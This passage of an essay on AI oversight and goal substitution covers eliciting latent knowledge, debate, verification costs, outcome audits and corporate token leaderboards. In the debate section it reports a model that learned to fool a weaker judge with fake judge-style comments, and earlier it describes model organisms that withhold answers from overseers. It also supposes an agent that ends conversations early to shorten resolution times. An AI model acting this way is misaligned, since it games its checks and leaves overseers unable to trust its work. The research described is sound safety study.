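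Another approach flags cases where a model's internal activity looks unusual, so that people can investigate. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that such detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They thought the method might suit low-stakes uses.

The problem was still open in 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, defined it mathematically and identified the human simulator's behaviour, giving answers that people would rate as true, as a natural result of training. They are pessimistic, as their title indicates, though a general impossibility would still leave room for methods that usually work on particular systems. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (October 2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent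 Knowledge*, were still improving the models on which researchers test such methods. They wanted a model that withholds an answer only when it judges that its overseer doesn't know it, that resists attempts to extract the answer, and that can still give it. Their best model resisted extraction much better than earlier ones, so the earlier models may have been too easy a test.

### Debate and AI critics

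In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it in experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants began with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, while advice from a single AI arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate helped only some of the weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

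Skilful rhetoric can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon or faulty logic. The researchers gave this style to the right side as often as the wrong one. It moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

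Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments made to look like the judge's own, and its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But the critic needed a word limit, because without one it won almost every round by writing at great length.

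A critic can help a judge without a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge also checked its claims instead of just summarising them. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a more cooperative method, in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. This method did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but slightly worse with stronger ones, though the comparison used only one pair of advisers.

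Researchers could score these experiments because they knew the answers, and the judges or debaters usually had the relevant evidence. Two debaters with only the police reports could tell Boyd that residents may have stopped calling the police, which would be valuable if he had never considered it. But neither could tell him how many offences there had been, because somebody would have to ask the residents to find that out.

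### When checking costs more than the work

A principal who can check an outcome may still consider it too expensive to do so. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking will become the main limit on what society gains from AI. On their account, the cost of having AI perform a measurable task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the work depends on human time and falls much less. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap".

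Suppose a task costs $100 for a person to do and $20 to check (invented figures). Checking is then a sixth of the total cost. If an AI system does the task for $1 and checking still costs $20, checking is about 95% of the total, so a firm can avoid nearly all of the cost by skipping it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this, because each firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the hidden harm. The economy would then fill with work that satisfies measurable proxies but not what people intended. People would also become less able to check, because AI would replace the junior jobs in which experts learn their skills.

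Only some kinds of verification remain as laborious as the argument requires. Checking every output takes more work as the number of outputs grows, but estimating how often a system succeeds requires only a random sample, which need not grow with the system's workload. However, a modest sample will usually miss rare disasters. If one case in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including such a case.

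AI could make checking cheaper too, but Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems share blind spots, so using one to verify another creates false confidence. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well panels of small language models judge whether answers are correct, offers some support for this. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Different models' mistakes don't always overlap so much, though. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven varied AI judges, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model. The warning is reasonable, but how far it applies depends on which systems do the checking.

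The assumption that others bear the harm also holds only in some cases. A software company whose AI system breaks its own product loses customers, whereas unreported burglaries do the police department no harm. Catalini and colleagues recommend making firms legally liable for harm, which would give firms a stronger reason to check. They also think people could learn through AI-driven practice, which might replace some of the experience junior jobs now provide.

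The measurability gap depends on what the principal wants. Ames would have to do a lot of work to verify that crime has fallen, but Cole can look at her screen to verify that reports have fallen. A principal who adopts the proxy no longer has to verify the real outcome. As outcomes become harder to verify, principals may therefore become more likely to adopt proxies as their goals, as well as to deploy AI carelessly, although nobody appears to have tested this.

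### An outcome audit

A principal can check a system's results by sampling, without checking all its work. For an outcome audit of the invented city, suppose there are 10,000 households and each of the 1,000 offences affects a different one. Then 90% of households experience no offence that year.

1. **Write down the aim before the system starts.** The officials could write that they want more households to avoid crime, whether or not anyone reports it. Everyone who will later read the results should help choose this aim, since managers who helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation.
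2. **Choose cases at random.** The auditor should draw households from a list of addresses, because police records leave out people who no longer call. Nobody should enter the chosen addresses into the AI system, which might otherwise learn to send extra patrols there.
3. **Have someone independent observe the outcome.** Interviewers who work for neither the police nor the system's supplier ask each household what happened to it that year. They should not see the dashboard first.
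4. **Compare the results with the report.** If 90% of households avoided crime in both years while reports fell by 40%, the fall in reports did not reflect a fall in crime. The interviewers can also ask victims whether they called the police.
5. **Decide in advance what result would retire the proxy.** The city might agree to stop judging the system by reported crime if reports improve while the share of households that avoid crime falls significantly. Otherwise officials could explain away any result they disliked.

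The number of interviews depends on how small a change the city wants to detect. Suppose it wants to notice if the share of households that avoid crime falls from 90% to 80%, which would mean that offences had doubled. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size (80% "power"). Carro and colleagues used these levels to plan their experiment. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the number of households needed in each year is approximately

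*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 households in each year. If each interview takes an hour, including repeat visits, one full-time interviewer could finish all 400 in about ten weeks. A city of a million households would need about the same number of interviews.

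Smaller changes require larger samples to detect. Boyd believes that offences fell from 1,000 to 600, which would have raised the share of households that avoided crime from 90% to 94%. The city would need to sample about 720 households in each year to distinguish that improvement from no change. Even then, an audit would miss a real improvement of that size one time in five, so a single audit that finds no improvement is not enough to conclude that there was none.

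The auditor should spend some of the budget on persuading reluctant households to answer, because interviewing more people does not remove the bias caused by refusals. To find out whether the AI system caused a change, the city would also need comparable districts that did not use it. The audit becomes less trustworthy if officials use its results to choose between AI systems, as Christiano warned.

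An audit works best when an ordinary person can recognise the outcome by looking or asking, as residents can with most burglaries. It is much less useful for an outcome that will take thirty years to appear or that no available expert can judge. For those outcomes, principals would need honest answers from the AI system or help from other AI systems, and the methods for getting either are still unreliable.

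### Who would ask for the audit

A principal can use these methods to find out what happened, but one who has adopted the proxy as the goal won't be led by the methods themselves to use them. Ames would pay for the interviews, and Boyd probably would too if someone explained why the reports might mislead him. Cole would see the interviews as ten weeks of work spent measuring something she doesn't count.

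Officials who still want less crime can make it harder for a successor like Cole to avoid the question. They could write the audit and the rule for retiring the proxy into the supplier's contract, pay for several years in advance, and have the auditor publish the results directly. But a later council can cancel a contract or close an office, as when Washington, D.C., lost its independent review unit, and councillors who judge the city by its reports may see the audit as an easy saving.

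## How firms and laboratories judged their own use of AI, 2025 to 2026

Companies that bought AI tools for their staff in 2025 and 2026 had to decide whether the tools were worth the money, and few had anything like an outcome audit to help them. Their experience offers a rough test of whether goal substitution happens in practice. The questions for each case are what the leaders, who are the principals here, said they wanted, whether their own standard of success changed, and what revealed the gap between measure and aim. In most cases, the leaders tracked how much their employees did with AI, a number that staff as well as AI systems could push up.

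### Why companies counted tokens

Most of these leaders said they wanted productivity, which is hard to observe in software work. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026), Ankit Jain, who founded a community for engineering leaders, points out that engineers spend their days deciding what to build, reviewing designs and helping stuck colleagues. Little of this work produces anything that can be counted. Companies once counted lines of code, until it became obvious that programmers could easily add useless ones.

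AI use is much easier to count. Language models process text in tokens, units of about four characters, and AI companies charge by the token. LeadDev's *Tokenmaxxing and the search for AI metrics that matter* (2026) explains that the token count is objective and automatic, covers thousands of engineers at once, and gives executives a dashboard when they are under pressure to prove their AI spending is paying off.

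At Honeycomb, a software company, the founders asked everyone to try to double their impact with AI over the following year. Engineers first asked how the company would measure that. Honeycomb decided to rely mostly on employees' own reports, and Emily Nakashima, its senior vice president of engineering, says these match what she sees in their work fairly well. But she adds that this requires a lot of trust, which many large companies don't have.

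### Meta's leaderboard

In 2025 Meta's head of personnel told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. An employee then built Claudeonomics, a leaderboard named after Anthropic's Claude models. It ranked the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices.

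Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Engineers at Meta told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that the top-ranked employees were producing throwaway work. One said careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages.

The leaderboard went down two days after the news site The Information reported on it in April 2026. A notice on the page said the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said the employee had decided to take it down without being asked. LeadDev later attributed the closure to concerns about rewarding consumption. If the notice was accurate, the ranking ended because of publicity, and its closure doesn't show that anyone at Meta had concluded tokens were a bad measure. Meta reportedly also had an official token dashboard for its software engineers.

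Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, still defended spending on AI by its results. He said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive". Bosworth may have been wrong about the results, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI made them faster, but that would be a factual mistake like Boyd's, not evidence that he had come to value usage for itself.

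Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sounded more like Cole when he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Taken literally, this means he would judge the engineer by the bill alone. But he had said days earlier that tokens would make engineers ten times as effective, and Nvidia sells the chips that process them. His optimism about AI and his commercial interest explain the remark at least as well as a change in how he judges engineers.

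One long-serving Meta engineer gave Gergely another explanation. The engineer suspected that Meta had wanted heavy usage all along, because records of people working with AI would help train its next coding model. If this one employee's guess is right, Meta's leaders resemble the managers in Kerr's essay who secretly wanted what they rewarded.

### Pointless tasks at other companies

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees worried that managers were watching the numbers anyway. This fits Ridgway's warning about measures that managers introduce only for information.

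A Microsoft engineer described asking AI questions that the company's documentation answered much faster, and having it build throwaway prototypes of features. The engineer was fairly new and did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, a business software company, an engineer said that a desktop tool showed each person the minimum they should spend, recently $100 on one coding assistant and $70 on another. Some staff reached the minimum by having the assistants build products unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If enough people do that, the average keeps rising without anyone getting more done.

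These employees knew the work was pointless, so they were gaming the measure, as were the officers in Vietnam who invented body counts. The accounts come from a few people who chose to talk to journalists, so they do not show how common the practice was.

### Uber's budget and the withdrawals

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and in June it capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had realised that maximising token use raised costs without necessarily improving productivity or business results.

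Amazon retired its dashboard, KiroRank, and a senior vice president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Microsoft had run a leaderboard since January. An executive there wrote that divisions would receive targets and might face restrictions, and that he wanted staff to focus on results for customers.

These reversals are evidence that the leaders had not permanently adopted usage as their goal. Cole would see no reason to retire a dashboard whose numbers were still rising. Uber's cap is weaker evidence than Naga's remark about productivity, because even a leader who valued usage for its own sake would have to stop when the money ran out. The overspending also doesn't prove that the tokens were wasted, since a very useful tool could exhaust a budget too.

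In a survey that LeadDev described in August 2026, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by token usage, and 57% said this was ineffective at measuring real value, much as Kinnard's generals had said of the body count. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 15% work somewhere that uses a measure they consider ineffective.

### Usage as a temporary target

Counting tokens may be reasonable for a while. Gil Luria, an analyst who thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy, also said that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. A company that wants its staff to learn a tool must first get them to open it, and token use is good evidence that they have.

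Angie Jones, who led work on AI tools at the payments company Block, tracked token use while staff were starting to use AI. Once adoption was clear, she told LeadDev, she "threw it out as it did nothing to measure developer productivity". This was a controlled use of a proxy. Jain thinks other companies went wrong by letting a measure meant for newcomers become a way to judge performance.

Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a leaderboard of employees' AI use in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the heaviest users what they are building. The company can also cut off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps, which has caught runaway AI agents and exposed faults in its systems. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar found that employees who spent unusually large amounts per token tended to be doing in-depth work, which a ranking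 by volume could miss.

Leaders who defend a count as a temporary target are most convincing when they have said beforehand what it is for and when they will stop using it. Otherwise, they can call any target temporary after it leads to embarrassing results.

### Salesforce's agentic work units

Salesforce proposed replacing token counts with "agentic work units", which are meant to measure the work that AI agents complete instead of the text they process, according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*. Madhav Thattai, a Salesforce executive, said he could run Claude Code in endless loops that led to nothing, and asked what the point would be if customers got little work out of it. Singapore Airlines uses the units to track how long AI agents take to resolve customers' problems.

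Resolution time is closer to what a passenger wants than a token count is. But an agent could shorten it by ending conversations early, much as a help desk technician can close tickets without fixing anything. Axios also objects that Salesforce designed the formula, decides what counts as a unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. Salesforce also sells the agents, so it benefits from a high count. The company says its platform has generated 2.4 billion units, but the formula's output is unique to each customer, so the meaning of the total is unclear.

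The new measure therefore repeats the problem unless customers check some of the "completed" work themselves. Thattai seems to understand this, since he said that "agentic transformation" is a bad goal for a customer and that he would rather they wanted customer satisfaction. But if Gergely's source is right, Salesforce was showing its own engineers a minimum token spend at around the same time. Two departments may simply have disagreed, but an outsider couldn't distinguish that from application capture.

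### A company that doubled its output of code

Token counts measure input, but a better-documented case involves a measure of output. In a June 2025 email, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, and named merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

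He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

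The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Output rose when each developer started using AI and barely changed when the target was announced, although everyone faced the same pressure from that day. These findings are good evidence that developers did not game the target, but He and colleagues stress that they don't show how much the added code accomplishes.

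Meanwhile, people were checking a smaller share of the code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's measure did not include review, much as the proxy in Neth's example did not include beauty. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands, might not have appeared yet.

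Using AI to write code may not inevitably reduce human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that showed such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for most of it.

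We can't tell whether the technology chief's standard changed, because the study records what developers did and not what their leaders thought, and Boyd and Cole would both have celebrated in April 2026. The results support the case for encouraging use early on. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and doubled only after about nine months, so a company that judged the tools after a few weeks might have given up too soon. However, productive developers may simply use AI more, and someone who asks AI for products they will never ship may learn very little.

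### From code to customers and profits

More code helps a company only if it leads to something that customers use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

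| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. In a simplified stage where code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) matter equally, output would be

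(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and beyond that more code adds almost nothing. Activity can therefore grow much more than results, even if every employee is honest and works hard.

A release is also only a proxy for usefulness. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on three of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, has not risen on any of them. The added apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The marketplace data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't include software that companies build for themselves.

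Firms can also judge their use of AI by its effect on profit. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Across companies of all sizes, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. But the share of respondents who said AI had any positive effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

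Companies could have made progress without changing this figure, because one that reported a small gain in 2025 and a large one in 2026 would count the same both times. But the share reporting a large effect also stayed at about 6%. The answers are people's own estimates, and no company can observe what it would have earned without AI. Some of the time AI saved may also have been wasted. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, two thirds said they had little or no guidance on how to use the time they saved.

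Most of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to invest more in AI anyway. That isn't evidence of goal substitution, because someone who expects profits to come late has a good reason to keep spending, though they would eventually have to set a deadline for those profits.

### Anthropic's index of its own research

AI laboratories face a similar problem when AI does their research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and none of the work reached AL5.

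Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. If those models tend to give AI too much credit, readers of the index will too. For example, if Claude summarizes a project and leaves out an engineer's discarded first attempts, another copy of Claude that reads the summary might conclude that Claude led the work, and the total would not reveal the mistake. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged both the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

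Surveying staff might not be better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, cites evidence that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Having outsiders rate a sample of projects from the original files would be a stronger check.

Anthropic also depends on automated systems to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases then reach a person. People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and learn about the rest only through the systems that sorted them.

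Anthropic clearly relies on AI reports, but there is little sign that it has adopted as its goal the share of its research and development that Claude drives, which it puts at over 25%. It published the index to inform the public about the pace of AI development, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. It also warned that a larger role for AI could make systems harder to understand or control, so it does not treat every rise in the figure as a success. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also repeated a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

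Anthropic has a commercial reason to advertise a capable model and has yet to carry out its planned check. But a better reason to suspect goal substitution would be a target for the share of work that Claude leads, or a claim that a higher share proves research is going better. That share can be a poor measure of research progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so Claude could lead more of the work without a proportional gain in speed. Conversely, METR criticised the earlier report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

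### Which mistakes send a bill

Companies corrected the token leaderboards within months, mainly because tokens cost money. Employees who inflated their token counts also raised the company's bill, and the people who received it had their own reasons to object. Staff could also recognise the pointless work and were willing to describe it to reporters. At the company whose output had doubled, the records were complete enough for outside researchers to measure the fall in human review without anyone having to complain.

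Many opaque outcomes produce no such invoice, and neglecting them can save money at first. A company that skips code review releases its software sooner, but may have to pay for repairs years later, when a fault appears in code that nobody understands. A customer service agent that ends difficult conversations early costs less to run, and some of the customers it fails will never complain. When the harm falls on outsiders, as Catalini and colleagues expect of much unverified work, the company may never pay for it. In the invented city, when residents stop calling the police, the department spends less on answering calls, and its crime figures improve too.
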